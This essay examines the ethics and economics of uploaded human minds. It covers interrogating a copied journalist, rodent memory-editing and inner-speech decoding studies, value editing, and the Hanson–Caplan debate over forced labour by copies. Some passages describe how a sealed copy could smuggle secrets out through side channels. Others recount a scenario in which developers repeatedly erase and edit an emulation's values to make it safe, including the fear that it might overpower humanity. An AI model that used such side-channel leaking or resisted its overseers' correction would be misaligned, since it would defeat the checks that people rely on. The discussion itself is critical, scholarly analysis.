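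The Spanish Inquisition had a better method. As Everything Is Horrible's *Does Torture Work?* explains, inquisitors refused to tell the victim what they wanted to know, then compared the confession with what other informants had told them. Marginal Revolution's *The Spanish Inquisition and the learning curve* (2020) quotes the scholar Ron Hassner, who found in the Inquisition's archives that torture often produced information matching what untortured witnesses said, though the inquisitors were still sceptical of it. Rewinding would help interrogators hide what they want to know, since an instance forgets any hint that slips out. Checking the confession would still require other informants, and further copies of the journalist can't serve as those informants.

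### What pressure does to recall and honesty

The captor could also hurt her. The largest body of evidence on whether this works is the US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 study of the CIA's interrogation programme, for which staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. According to the study's findings, reproduced in Reuters' *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices*, seven of the 39 detainees known to have undergone the CIA's harsh techniques produced no intelligence, and several fabricated information during or after them. Other detainees gave significant accurate intelligence before the CIA used the techniques on them, or without ever undergoing them.

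In the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014), Senator Dianne Feinstein said that the committee had checked 20 of the CIA's own examples of success and that none held up. The CIA had sometimes acted on false information from detainees and wrongly concluded that its interrogations were working. Building rapport had produced good intelligence, as had confronting detainees with facts the interrogators already knew. A captor who rewinds his prisoner should be very good at confronting her with known facts, because he can collect them in one session and use them in the next.

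The committee worked from documents, conducted no interviews, and approved the study by only nine votes to six. In its reply, which Calabresi (2014) covered, the CIA disputed the committee's verdict on most of the 20 cases and argued that nobody could know whether milder methods would have obtained the same information. Interrogators of living people can't settle that question because they can't question the same detainee twice from the same starting point, but a captor who could fork an uploaded mind could try different methods on identical copies.

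O'Mara gives two main reasons why torture produces bad information. The first is that it damages memory. In *The captive brain*, O'Mara (2018) argues that extreme stress pushes the brain outside the range in which it works well, yielding proportionally less useful information and more false leads. According to Scientific American's *How torture may inhibit accurate confessions*, he also warns that things the captor says can become part of the captive's own memory. The second reason is that captives learn that talking brings relief, whether or not what they say is true.

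Rewinding between trials largely prevents memory damage and the captor's suggestions from carrying over, because it restores a memory free of both. But every new instance in pain still has the same reason to say whatever will make the pain stop.

The evidence on memory is also less settled than O'Mara suggests. In Trinity College Dublin's *Why Torture Doesn’t Work* (2015), he acknowledges that there are no scientific studies of torture, for ethical reasons, so he reasons from research on fear, cold, sleep loss and similar stresses. *The effects of stress on eyewitness memory* reports a survey in which 84% of one group of memory experts and 64% of another agreed that severe stress generally harms eyewitness memory. But the journalist formed her memories calmly and is stressed only when the captor asks her to recall them. The editorial *The impact of internal and external influences on memory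 and their relevance* notes that a review by Marr and colleagues found mixed evidence on the effects of stress during recall.

Experiments on milder questioning support the point about honesty. Catlin and colleagues combined 29 experiments in which the researchers knew whether each mock suspect was guilty. Accusatory questioning made the odds of a false confession 4.4 times as high as under an information-gathering approach, which relies on rapport and open questions. It produced no more true confessions, and probably fewer. Confronting suspects with exaggerated or invented evidence also led to more false confessions and fewer true ones than information-gathering did. Most of the subjects were American college students with little at stake, and confessing to something is different from revealing a secret, so these figures would not apply directly to the journalist.

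Still, a captor who wants the source's name and cares only about results would do better to be friendly or to impersonate a friend. The same evidence is much less reassuring about the passphrase, because a computer can test every answer. Torture that produces one true answer among a hundred lies is then good enough, though it would be nearly useless for finding a source.

### Reading the answer from the brain

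An emulation's host can record all of its simulated neurons, so a captor might try to read the secret without getting the journalist to say it. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment, on four people with severe paralysis or speech loss who had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, including speech. Three of them silently imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a computer decoded the words in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the computer got 14% to 33% of words wrong, depending on the person. With 125,000 words, which two participants tried, it got 26% to 54% wrong.

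Those participants were trying to be understood. To test whether a device could pick up private speech, Kunz and colleagues asked one woman to memorise a sequence of three arrows and then reproduce it with a joystick. They didn't tell her to use words, but they could identify the direction at each position from her brain activity more often than chance, apparently because she was silently repeating something like "up right up". When two other participants counted shapes on a screen, the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted. Freer thought was much harder to decode, and when participants thought about a favourite film quotation or similar prompts, the output was mostly gibberish.

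The arrow test is the most relevant to a passphrase, because both involve a short sequence that someone may repeat silently. Asking the journalist for her passphrase might bring it to mind even as she refuses to answer. At the best large-vocabulary error rate of 26%, a decoder would get all of a six-word passphrase right about 16% of the time (0.74^6) if errors were independent. That estimate is optimistic for the captor, because such decoders use a language model to guess which words are likely to follow one another, and a good passphrase is a string of unrelated words. But the captor could repeat the question across many instances and test every guess.

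The captor would have far better recordings than Kunz and colleagues, whose participants had at most 384 electrodes each. But he would find it difficult to train the decoder without her cooperation, since the participants had supplied up to an hour of imagined sentences on request, as well as earlier recordings of attempted speech. Words produced similar patterns whether participants imagined saying them, read them silently or heard them, so he might be able to train a decoder by playing recordings to an instance that refused to cooperate, though nobody has shown that this works. The decoder would also reveal only what she was putting into words at the time, not memories she wasn't thinking about.

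Kunz and colleagues also tested a lock that stops the device from decoding anything until the user silently says a keyword. In real-time tests with one participant, it correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time. The lock helps prevent a device from broadcasting a patient's thoughts by accident, but it doesn't protect against a captor, who can write his own decoding software without it.

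### Copies as witnesses and go-betweens

In Hanson's society of emulated people, the same techniques also have lawful and consensual uses. *The Age of Em* proposes using archived copies to establish what someone knew or intended. A court trying a woman for murder could start a copy saved shortly before the death and ask what she was planning. The copy has no memory of the killing and has had no time to prepare a defence, so its answers could be better evidence than anything the defendant says a year later, and could also clear her. But a prosecutor who controls the saved state has the same powers as a captor, and could question 500 instances and show the jury the one that sounded guilty. The court would have to know how many interrogations he had run and see all of them.

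Hanson also imagines police officers making short-lived copies of themselves, which he calls spurs, to search private information. The spur reads everything, reports only violations of the law, and then ends or retires, so the original officer never learns about the suspect's illnesses or love affairs. This could be less intrusive than an ordinary search if the laws are decent. But where leaking to the press is a crime, the spur would report a journalist's source.

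His most detailed proposal, in Overcoming Bias' *Bits Of Secrets*, is a sealed box that returns a single bit, yes or no. Suppose the journalist wants to convince her editor that the source is genuine without naming him. She and the editor each put a copy of themselves in the box, an isolated simulation where her copy explains everything to his. The editor's copy then answers yes or no, and the system erases the box with both copies in it. The original editor learns only the answer, which he has reason to trust because a copy of himself chose it.

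Hanson warns that if the box also reported how long the conversation took or how confident the editor's copy was, that copy could use the extra information to smuggle out part of the secret. A record of which files the copies had consulted could also reveal something about it. He therefore recommends a fixed running time, unobservable access to a standard set of sources and a one-bit answer. The journalist's copy might also threaten the editor's copy by revealing that she had arranged to harm the original editor if the answer was no. To prevent this, Hanson would add an independent judge who is hard to hurt and can declare the result void.

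The protection also depends on how often people use the box. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one person out of about a million, so an employer or court that could demand a new box every day could identify the source within three weeks. Whoever runs the computer can also copy the box before erasing it, and keep an instance that has just said the name aloud.

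## Editing memories, motives and loyalties

The journalist wakes with the same reasons for protecting her source every time her captor rewinds her. If he could edit her, he might remove those reasons, or make her so loyal to him that she would give him the name when he asked. Nobody can edit a person in this way, but neuroscientists have planted, suppressed and restored simple memories in rats and mice.

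### False and switchable memories in rodents

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, made mice afraid of a box where nothing bad had happened to them. A genetic change and a virus together made neurons that fired during a chosen period respond to blue light. The period began when the researchers removed a drug from the animals' food and ended when they put it back. Each mouse explored box A during this period. The next day, the researchers gave it foot shocks in a different box, B, while shining light into its brain to reactivate the neurons that had fired in box A. Back in box A, the mouse froze, a sign of fear, although it had never had a shock there. It did not freeze in a third box, C.

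The first experiment compared eight mice that had light-sensitive neurons with six that went through the same routine without them. A second version with groups of 11 and 12 also produced the false fear. Nine more mice with light-sensitive neurons got no light during the shocks and did not come to fear box A. In a further test, mice with the false memory avoided a harmless chamber when they could choose another. As a side effect, the edited mice were less afraid than the others of box B, where the shocks had really happened.

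The method worked in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where two different boxes activated sets of cells that overlapped by only about 1%. It failed in a neighbouring region called CA1, where the overlap was 30%. This suggests that a loyalty would be hard to edit, since it presumably depends on neurons that do many other jobs.

*Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023) describes a later use of the same method on memories from infancy. Researchers gave 63-day-old mice shocks while reactivating neurons that had fired when the animals explored a box at 17 days old. The mice then feared that box, even though mice normally lose access to memories from so early an age.

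Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, switched a memory off and on. They taught 12 rats to associate a foot shock with pulses of light delivered to nerve fibres that carry sound signals into the amygdala, a region essential for this kind of learning. The rats showed fear by no longer pressing a lever for a reward. The researchers then sent 900 pulses along the same fibres, one per second, which weakens the synapses. A day later the rats pressed the lever as if they had forgotten the shock. Five fast bursts, which strengthen the synapses, brought the fear back by the following day, and the researchers then repeated the cycle. Fast bursts alone did not frighten rats that had never learned the association, so the method could restore a memory but not create one. *Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation* reports a later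 repetition with mice, in which weakening the synapses reduced fear of a tone for up to 14 days without affecting fear of the place where they had been shocked.

Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, weakened and strengthened fear memories in mice. They adapted the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn a gene called *Arc* up or down without changing its DNA sequence, and did so only in neurons that had fired while the mice learned to fear a box where they received a shock. Turning the gene down weakened the memory (nine mice against nine controls). Turning it up strengthened the memory (11 against nine) but had no effect on mice that had received no shock. In another experiment, a second protein, which blocks the CRISPR tool, cancelled the strengthening within three days. The edits also worked in both directions four days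 after training, when a memory has settled and is normally harder to change.

These groups are small, and the method only adjusts the strength of an existing memory. Its effect may also depend on the brain region. *CRISPR inhibition of activity-dependent Arc expression in the adult mouse brain* (2026) reports that mice with the same gene suppressed in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, still preferred a place they associated with cocaine and still recognised familiar objects. A 2026 review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, notes that the field's most important principles come almost exclusively from studies of unpleasant memories. Changes in how much a mouse freezes in a box are weak evidence that allegiances can be changed.

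### What an emulation would add

The host of an emulation could edit it without a virus, surgery or optical fibre. He could record every simulated neuron while the journalist thought about her source, change any synapse, and run the edited copy beside an unedited one that was identical before the edit, whereas Ramirez and colleagues had to compare different mice. If an edit went wrong, he could restore her exactly. Coda and colleagues needed a second protein and several days to undo a single change.

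The host could also adapt the false-memory experiment. If he found the neurons that fire when she thinks about her source and reactivated them while making her feel disgust, she might come to dislike the man without knowing why. But she could still refuse to name him, because she believes that journalists keep their promises. She did not form that belief in a single experience, so the host could not have labelled its neurons the way the experiment labelled those for box A.

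Access to every synapse would not tell him which ones hold the belief, or what else they do. Even in mice, researchers are unsure what they are changing:

- ESPCI's *How the hippocampus builds memory piece by piece* (2026), a news item from a Paris science school, describes experiments in which only some of the neurons active during learning formed the core of a fear memory.
- Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, found that when they stimulated labelled neurons, unlabelled ones adjusted their firing too. The hippocampus kept its own pattern of activity and did not reproduce the one they had imposed.
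- A 2020 critique, *Terminological and Epistemological Issues in Current Memory Research*, notes that the hippocampal cells involved in a memory of a place overlap by only about 15% over 30 days, and that one set of cells can take part in many memories.
- The Transmitter's *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’* (2026) covers researchers who argue that astrocytes, brain cells that are not neurons, hold part of a memory. If they are right, a host who edited only the neurons might leave some of the old memory in place.

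Instead of editing synapses, an attacker could often fake an experience, such as by showing the upload a forged message in which her source betrays her to the police. She would form an ordinary false belief, and her own brain would make all the necessary changes. This works better for changing factual beliefs than values, but many loyalties depend on beliefs about who has been loyal in return.

### The dispute over how far editing could go

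Hanson expects editing to stay crude, so the ems in *The Age of Em* tolerate only a limited set of tweaks, but that set could still be large. He assumes 1,000 useful tweaks are available when he argues that wages will fall close to the cost of hardware. A host could combine these into 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The host would need only one combination that worked, even if most were useless or harmful.

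In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested shaping emulations' motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. These could become much more precise than real drugs, because whoever runs an emulation can directly access every part of the simulated brain and easily run controlled experiments. Bostrom left open whether anyone could set an emulation's values precisely enough to rely on them.

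In a 2010 paper, Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, by which he meant groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group. In his account, this extreme loyalty comes mostly from selection. A host could use the saved states, loyalty tests and frequent replacements he describes without knowing what any synapse does. So even if Hanson is right about editing, emulations could still end up fanatically loyal.

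Selection helps an employer more than it helps a captor. An employer can scan a thousand people and keep the most devoted, but a captor who wants the name of a journalist's source needs that journalist, because only she knows it. He can choose among her moods and saved states, but if she would protect her source in all of them, he has to edit her mind.

Hanson's limit also depends on brains remaining poorly understood. Artificial intelligence has already advanced further than he assumed it would before emulations arrived, and with AI doing much of the research, people may understand brains far better by the time anyone can emulate a person. I would therefore not count on ignorance of the brain to protect an uploaded mind for long.

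### Searching instead of understanding

A host who doesn't know which change will make the journalist loyal can try many. He saves her state, makes a batch of copies with a different change in each, and gives them all the same test. He keeps the copy that comes closest to what he wants, deletes the others, and makes the next batch from the survivor.

He couldn't go through the synapses one at a time. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion, so testing each for one second would take about three million years of experienced time, and changing one synapse would rarely make a visible difference. He would do better to vary larger things, such as how strongly one region responds to dopamine, or all the connections between two groups of neurons.

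Suppose he needs 50 successive improvements, finding each one takes N edits on average, and testing each edit takes one day of a copy's life. The copies then live through a total of 50 × N days. The last column of the table assumes he runs 1,000 instances at 1,000 times human speed.

| Trial edits per improvement | Time the copies experience | Time outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 137 years | 72 minutes |
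| 100,000 | 13,700 years | 5 days |
| 10 million | 1.4 million years | 16 months |

Based on Hanson's estimate of hardware prices, this would cost as much as running a million instances at normal speed, which few early hosts could afford. Once hosts could afford it, they would wait very little, and the copies would suffer nearly all of the harm. Many copies would wake confused, frightened or unable to think, and nearly all would be deleted.

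Some copies would also pass the host's test without being loyal. If one edit in 100,000 makes her loyal, and one in 10,000 makes her so apathetic or confused that she goes along with anything, only one in 11 passing copies will be loyal. To tell them apart, he would need longer and harsher tests in which the copies had something to gain by betraying him.

A much faster method may exist. Engineers who train artificial neural networks calculate how a small change to each connection would affect the network's score, then adjust billions of connections at once. They don't need to know what any one connection does. Nobody knows whether this would work on an emulated person, and the all-or-nothing firing of neurons makes the calculation harder. If it did work, the host would need far fewer copies, and Hanson's point about poorly understood brains would be much weaker.

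Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine such a search from beginning to end in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers. She is barely coherent for several million years of processing, and then her mental life resembles dreaming or psychosis. After about another million years, she can think clearly. OpenMind then tests whether her goals conflict with human interests. Each time she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again.

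Some adjustments repeatedly make Emma anxious or afraid when she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. The company puts her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her new goals survive them. This stage takes about ten million years of her time but just under two years outside, a ratio that 5,000 copies running at 1,000 times human speed would produce. Groups of copies then undergo another ten billion years of testing. Bradley and Saad chose an extreme case to collect in one story the wrongs that developers could easily commit, and do not offer it as a forecast.

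### What is wrong with altering a mind's values

Bradley and Saad identify ten ethical challenges in Emma's treatment: wrongful creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Two of these directly concern changing a mind's values. OpenMind brainwashes Emma when it deletes beliefs that conflict with its plans, such as her growing conviction that humans should not dominate AI systems. It stunts her when it impairs her ability to seek power, improve herself or revise her own values. The stunting makes the brainwashing worse because Emma can no longer undo it through her own reasoning.

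Parents and teachers also shape people's values, usually without asking, but Bradley and Saad object that OpenMind systematically bypasses the processes by which Emma would normally form beliefs, and does so for its own purposes. That seems to me the right place to draw the line, though the line is blurry. The forged message about the journalist's source is still manipulation, even though it works through her normal reasoning. As with deleting a belief, the host would do it whether or not the result was true or good for her.

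The argument does not depend on certainty that emulations can feel. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to assign less than a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter about as much as a human's. Even at 1%, ten million years of testing amounts to an expected 100,000 years of mistreatment.

They consider several replies on OpenMind's behalf, including that the company could make up for the harm by giving Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. They answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who notes that he can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that he once supported her pay rise. Benefiting one individual also doesn't compensate another, so a happy life for the final Emma does nothing for the copies that OpenMind discarded.

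Hanson's ems might dispute that last step. They regard a short-lived copy that ends after its task as a part of themselves they choose not to remember, and on that view the survivor and the discarded copies share a single life. Unlike the captor's journalist, though, Hanson's ems choose to make such copies. And whether or not the two share a life, a copy that spends its only day in terror gets no benefit from the survivor's contentment.

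OpenMind might also argue that the alternatives are worse, because a less scrupulous rival would get there first or an untested emulation might overpower humanity. Bradley and Saad reply that the first excuse helps create the race between companies, since every company can use it. The danger to humanity is harder to dismiss, because a mind that can copy itself and run very fast could do enormous damage. But they point out that OpenMind knowingly created this danger, so it can't easily claim self-defence. A captor holding a copy of a journalist on his own server couldn't claim self-defence at all, because the copy threatens nobody until he runs it.

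A third reply is to create a mind that wants what its makers want. The philosopher Steve Petersen imagines a machine that produces artificial people who want above all to serve, and argues that using it could be permissible. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious scientific instrument that dives joyfully into the sun because its designers made it want to. Bradley and Saad doubt that these cases are innocent, partly because such beings may get no chance to reflect on their values and change them. Emma could not start out that way, because OpenMind can't program her values directly and has to mould them through years of manipulation. These cases are even less like that of an uploaded person, who arrives with her own values, some of which the host has to destroy.

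### Consent given after the edit

After a successful edit, the journalist might say that she is glad of the change and would agree to it again. Bradley and Saad give four reasons to distrust such consent from Emma. First, she can't have agreed beforehand to the process that made her willing. Second, her consent isn't informed, because the testing works only if OpenMind deceives her. Third, a company engineered her consent to something that would normally do severe harm and that mainly benefits others. Such consent needs unusually strong evidence that it is valid, just as doctors require stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Fourth, her mind keeps changing so drastically that her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

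The first reason is weaker for an uploaded person, because she existed before the edit and someone could have asked for her consent. Some edits might therefore be acceptable. A woman who relives an assault every night might want a doctor to weaken the memory, much as Coda and colleagues weakened fear in mice, and Bradley and Saad's argument gives no reason to object. But the doctor must not be able to restore her to an earlier state and keep rephrasing the question until one instance agrees.

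If the captor asks the journalist only after the edit, her agreement is evidence of little except that the edit worked. He might still have the state he saved beforehand, and a court could run it and ask her. The earlier journalist would presumably be horrified. I think her answer should settle whether the captor wronged her, because his edit produced the later answer.

Rescuers would still have to decide what to do with the edited journalist. She may have lived for years with her new loyalties, and made friends and plans of her own. Replacing her with the earlier state would erase those years against her will, which is close to what the captor did. Rescuers could instead run the earlier journalist separately and let the edited one decide whether to change back. They would then have two people to look after, one of whom might try to return to the captor.

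## Forced labour by copied minds

The journalist's captor needs one particular person, and has little use for her once he knows her source. An owner who wants labour can use anybody who is good at the job, and run as many copies of her as he has computers for. The economists Robin Hanson and Bryan Caplan argued on their blogs for much of June and July 2016 about whether forcing emulated workers to work would be profitable. Hanson expects most of them to be poor but free, while Caplan expects most to be slaves. With no emulated workers to study, they argued from economic theory and the history of slavery.

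### Cheap copies and low wages

*The Age of Em* assumes that uploaded minds, which it calls ems, become cheap while human-level AI is still far off. A firm could then train one good lawyer and copy her a million times. Human wages can stay high partly because a new worker takes decades to raise and train, but a new em needs only a computer, and factories can build computers quickly.

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, describes an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Because there is no limit on how many copies of her there can be, even a few people like her would lower the pay of every contract lawyer. In a passage of *The Age of Em* reproduced on Econlib, Hanson likewise assumes that enough ems (uploaded minds) are willing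 to copy themselves and that they haven't organised to keep wages up.

Hanson gave a formula for the resulting wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* For each job,

w = h + T/n + e

where h is the cost of running the hardware, T is the cost of training one em for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and e is whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete. He expects almost all wages to settle within about a factor of four of hardware costs. Ems on such wages needn't go hungry or fall ill. They can pay for the computer they run on and not much else.

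Hanson therefore thinks em slavery would be possible but not very profitable, because an owner who pays no wages saves almost nothing if a free em costs barely more than her hardware. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, he supports this with Paul Krugman's account of serfdom. By 1300 Europe was so crowded that labour was cheap, and serfdom had disappeared. Russia's rulers imposed it in the 16th century, when newly opened land made labour scarce and peasants could have bargained for more.

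### Slavery, debt and the difficulty of the job

Caplan told Hanson to read the literature on the economics of slavery, and Hanson responded with a summary of it, *The Future of Slavery*. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. A slave is someone whose rights all belong to somebody else, but owners have used them in different ways:

- Under full control, the owner dictates the work and enforces it with pain, as on galleys, in mines and on cotton plantations.
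- Under mixed control, the slave decides many details of the work, rarely suffers deliberate pain and keeps some income. This was more common in households and in complex jobs.
- Under debt, the worker chooses a job and a home and hands over a fixed sum, a share of earnings, or both.
- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates.

The most profitable arrangement depends on how much it costs to watch the workers, how pain affects their motivation, how much damage they could do by sabotage or theft, and who knows the work best. A programmer, unlike a man rowing a galley, can tell an owner that a two-hour task takes six hours, or leave a flaw in the code that nobody finds for a year. Since Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, he concludes that full control would rarely be worth the trouble and that "debt should be good enough".

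He concedes that computers make workers easier to watch and harder to lose. He also concedes that where slavery is legal, one productive slave can be copied enough times to fill a whole sector, so a shortage of victims would not limit slavery.

In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) put slaves at no less than 25% of the population in every Southern state, and 57% in South Carolina, correcting Hanson's figure of about 10% for the South. Hansen also pointed out that the South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves. This undercuts Hanson's suggestion that Southern owners might not have converted slaves into debtors because credit markets failed. That leaves Hanson's preferred explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations. So brutality can be profitable when the work is simple enough, and the argument depends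 on how much em work would resemble picking cotton.

### Caplan's five steps

Caplan laid out his case in July 2016:

1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them.
2. Humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what situation the copies wake up in. Without moral or legal barriers, they would follow their own interests, and slavery would be an option.
3. Those barriers aside, an owner's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that he doesn't know how much they are capable of, especially if he can choose docile people to begin with.
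4. Copying tells him. He makes a few dozen copies, gives them life-or-death incentives to excel and sees what they accomplish. Then he demands the same from every copy, on pain of torture.
5. Nothing would later undo this. Kindness would cost more as the em population grew, and ems bred for docility would be unlikely to rebel.

The fourth step depends on Caplan's explanation of why past slave owners were sometimes lenient, which appears in his June reply to Hanson about *The Age of Em*. An owner who threatened to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of them. If all his workers are copies of one person, he can set a quota he knows each can meet.

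Caplan regards all this as good news because humans would be rich and ems, which he doubts would be conscious, would not suffer. Anyone who thinks ems might be conscious can accept his forecast and still regard the outcome as bad.

The first step in his argument is hard to test. In a later post, Caplan (2016) predicts that people would treat ems worse than other mammals and more like videogame characters, citing episodes of *The Twilight Zone* as evidence. His readers replied by pointing to stories in which people pity robots.

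The fourth step is flawed because an owner can use copies to measure ability but not luck. Suppose he runs 36 identical copies and sets the quota at the best one's output. If results vary at all by chance, the next copy has only a 1 in 37 chance of beating that figure, so he would again be punishing nearly everyone. If he sets the quota low enough for an unlucky copy to meet, the others can slack. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, added that trials reveal ability only if the tasks stay much the same. He also noted that a human who checks on fast ems once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time, as the owner of a sailing ship left its crew on a long voyage.

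### Whether terror works on lawyers

Hanson's first reply, in *Caplan Debate Status*, was that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or be killed against their will. This is a good reason to think the first ems would be promised decent treatment, but a weaker reason to think anyone would keep those promises. Some people would also be unable to bargain. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of revival. The same essay predicts that investors would look for capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", which is close to Caplan's second and third steps.

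The larger disagreement is about productivity. Caplan asked in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* why owners wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and threaten them with pain. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that pain seems to motivate only the most routine and physical work. Caplan objected that the research behind this claim covers workers who are free to quit, and that employers who hurt free workers would lose them. The objection is fair, and Hanson's evidence doesn't answer it.

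Caplan's evidence is thin, though. His main example is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. They also had prestige, privileges and a recent war to motivate them, so their success doesn't show what fear achieved by itself.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson asked Caplan to name any highly productive workers who are robot-like in the way Caplan describes. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly predicted that employers would drug ems into thinking of nothing but work. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that workers who take breaks get more done, and that a wandering mind finds problems a focused one misses. He doubts that torture would make talented people more productive in the long run. But an owner who can restore his workers from a saved copy can avoid the long-run effects by starting a rested copy every morning, frightening it, and deleting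 it before the damage shows.

They also disagreed about docility. Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on scaring them, and that this is why American owners sent defiant slaves to "breakers". Hanson argued in *My Caplan Turing Test* that owners would make docility their top priority only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, in which case slavery is a costly system. If they do select for docility, they get workers who are worse at taking initiative or persuading people, so he concluded that free workers have the advantage either way.

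Prices from the American South suggest that owners did value some form of docility. According to Econlib, a skilled blacksmith sold for 55% more than a prime field hand, and a disabled or unreliable slave for up to 65% less. The second figure combines illness with defiance, so it is weak evidence. Hanson's dilemma is weaker for ems than for plantation slaves, because an owner needs to find only one brilliant and docile person to copy. The owner might also try to make a brilliant person loyal by editing their mind.

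### What an owner would gain

Suppose, as Hanson does in his post on minimum wages, that an em costs $10 a year to run and a free em earns $100. Let q be a forced worker's output as a fraction of a free worker's, and m the yearly cost of watching and coercing her. The owner's yearly gain per copy, before any training costs, is

G = qw − h − m

| Assumptions | Wage $100 (ten times hardware) | Wage $40 (four times) | Wage $10 (equal) |
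|---|---|---|---|
| Same output, no cost of coercion | $90 | $30 | $0 |
| Output 30% lower, coercion costs $2 | $58 | $16 | −$5 |
| Output 30% higher, coercion costs $2 | $118 | $40 | $1 |

The second row leans towards Hanson's view of forced labour and the third towards Caplan's. When wages are ten times hardware costs, it barely matters who is right. A forced worker covers her costs by producing 12% as much as a free one, so resentment and slacking would not protect anyone. When wages equal hardware costs, she has to produce 120% as much as a free worker for the owner to break even, so slavery survives only if Caplan is right about terror.

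The middle column is the top of the range where Hanson expects wages to settle. Much of the profit could therefore remain even in his mature economy, depending on how much of the gap between wages and hardware costs is spent on training.

The danger is greatest early on, when ems are cheap to run but still too few to bring wages down. That stage might not last, because an owner who makes $58 a year on $10 of hardware will buy more computers and run more copies, and so will his rivals, until wages fall. But by then the owners may have become rich enough to shape the law.

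A minimum wage could prolong the dangerous stage. Hanson warns that if the law holds pay at $100 while the cost stays at $10, many people will be tempted to copy ems against their will into secret computers and torture them to work. Stopping this might require continual inspection of every object that could house a computer. He thinks letting wages fall to near subsistence is more robust. The table supports his point about the temptation, but his remedy would deprive free ems of nearly everything they could have earned above their costs, and it wouldn't help victims whose owners aren't after money.

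Small obstacles are enough to deter em slavery when slave labour is only slightly cheaper than free labour. A commenter on Hanson's summary of the slavery literature observed that if a product costs $100 when made by slaves and $101 when made by free ems, even a mild distaste for slavery will lead buyers to choose the one made by free ems.

### When the copy is stolen

Training changes the result, because an honest employer has to recover its cost and a thief doesn't. Suppose training the contract lawyer costs $1 million, spread over 100,000 legal copies that each work for a year. That adds $10 to each copy's other costs of $10, so the wage can't settle below $20. If coerced copies produce 30% less and coercion costs $2 per copy, an owner who paid for the training loses $8 on each copy, while a thief who steals a trained copy makes $2.

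If a million legal copies share the cost of training, the wage can fall to $11, and the thief loses $4.30 per copy. Stolen labour is therefore most profitable in trades where training is expensive and few legal copies share its cost. A thief also has to recover the cost of the theft, but he can spread it over as many copies as he chooses to run. In 1994, Hanson compared trained uploads to software and warned that someone who loses one copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves".

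An owner can also save on rest. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per working hour as one who works eight and rests for sixteen. If free workers insist on evenings off and their $10 wage covers that time, an owner who deletes each copy after its shift gets the same hours of work for about $3.30 of hardware. Even with lower output and the cost of coercion, he still makes about $1.70. Hanson expects this advantage to disappear because he thinks most free ems will choose to make such short-lived copies themselves.

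### Agreeing before the copy exists

In Hanson's example, a contract lawyer agrees to the terms of being copied before the copy exists, so the copy wakes up remembering that it agreed. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy starts with none of them. It may even start in debt, with a loan for the brain and body it runs on.

The lawyer's consent is better than any a child gives to being born. Nobody can ask a copy beforehand whether it wants to exist, and she is the best stand-in it could have because she shares its memories and values up to the moment of copying. But she isn't neutral, since she may gain from the deal and only the copy will do the work and find out if it is unbearable.

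So the agreement can justify starting a copy on stated terms, but it can't justify holding her to them by force if she changes her mind. Hanson similarly says of ordinary work that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker resembles a slave. A reader of his blog Overcoming Bias argued that an em whose host deletes her for not working is a slave because, unlike a man who starves for lack of a job, she is being killed by someone.

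Running an em more slowly costs less, so a host could keep one alive without work for very little money. A lawyer who costs $10 a year to run at normal speed would cost one cent a year at a thousandth of that speed. She would experience less than nine hours in each outside year, but she would be alive and not working. A host who says she must work or be deleted because somebody has to pay for the computer is refusing to spend one cent a year. It is therefore easier to distinguish a poor worker from a forced one among ems than among people with bodies to feed.

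The lender would still want to be repaid. Hanson suggests in a 1994 essay that lenders could refuse credit to anyone whose copies have deliberately defaulted. The lawyer's other copies would then have a reason to press her to keep working, but no one would have to hurt her.

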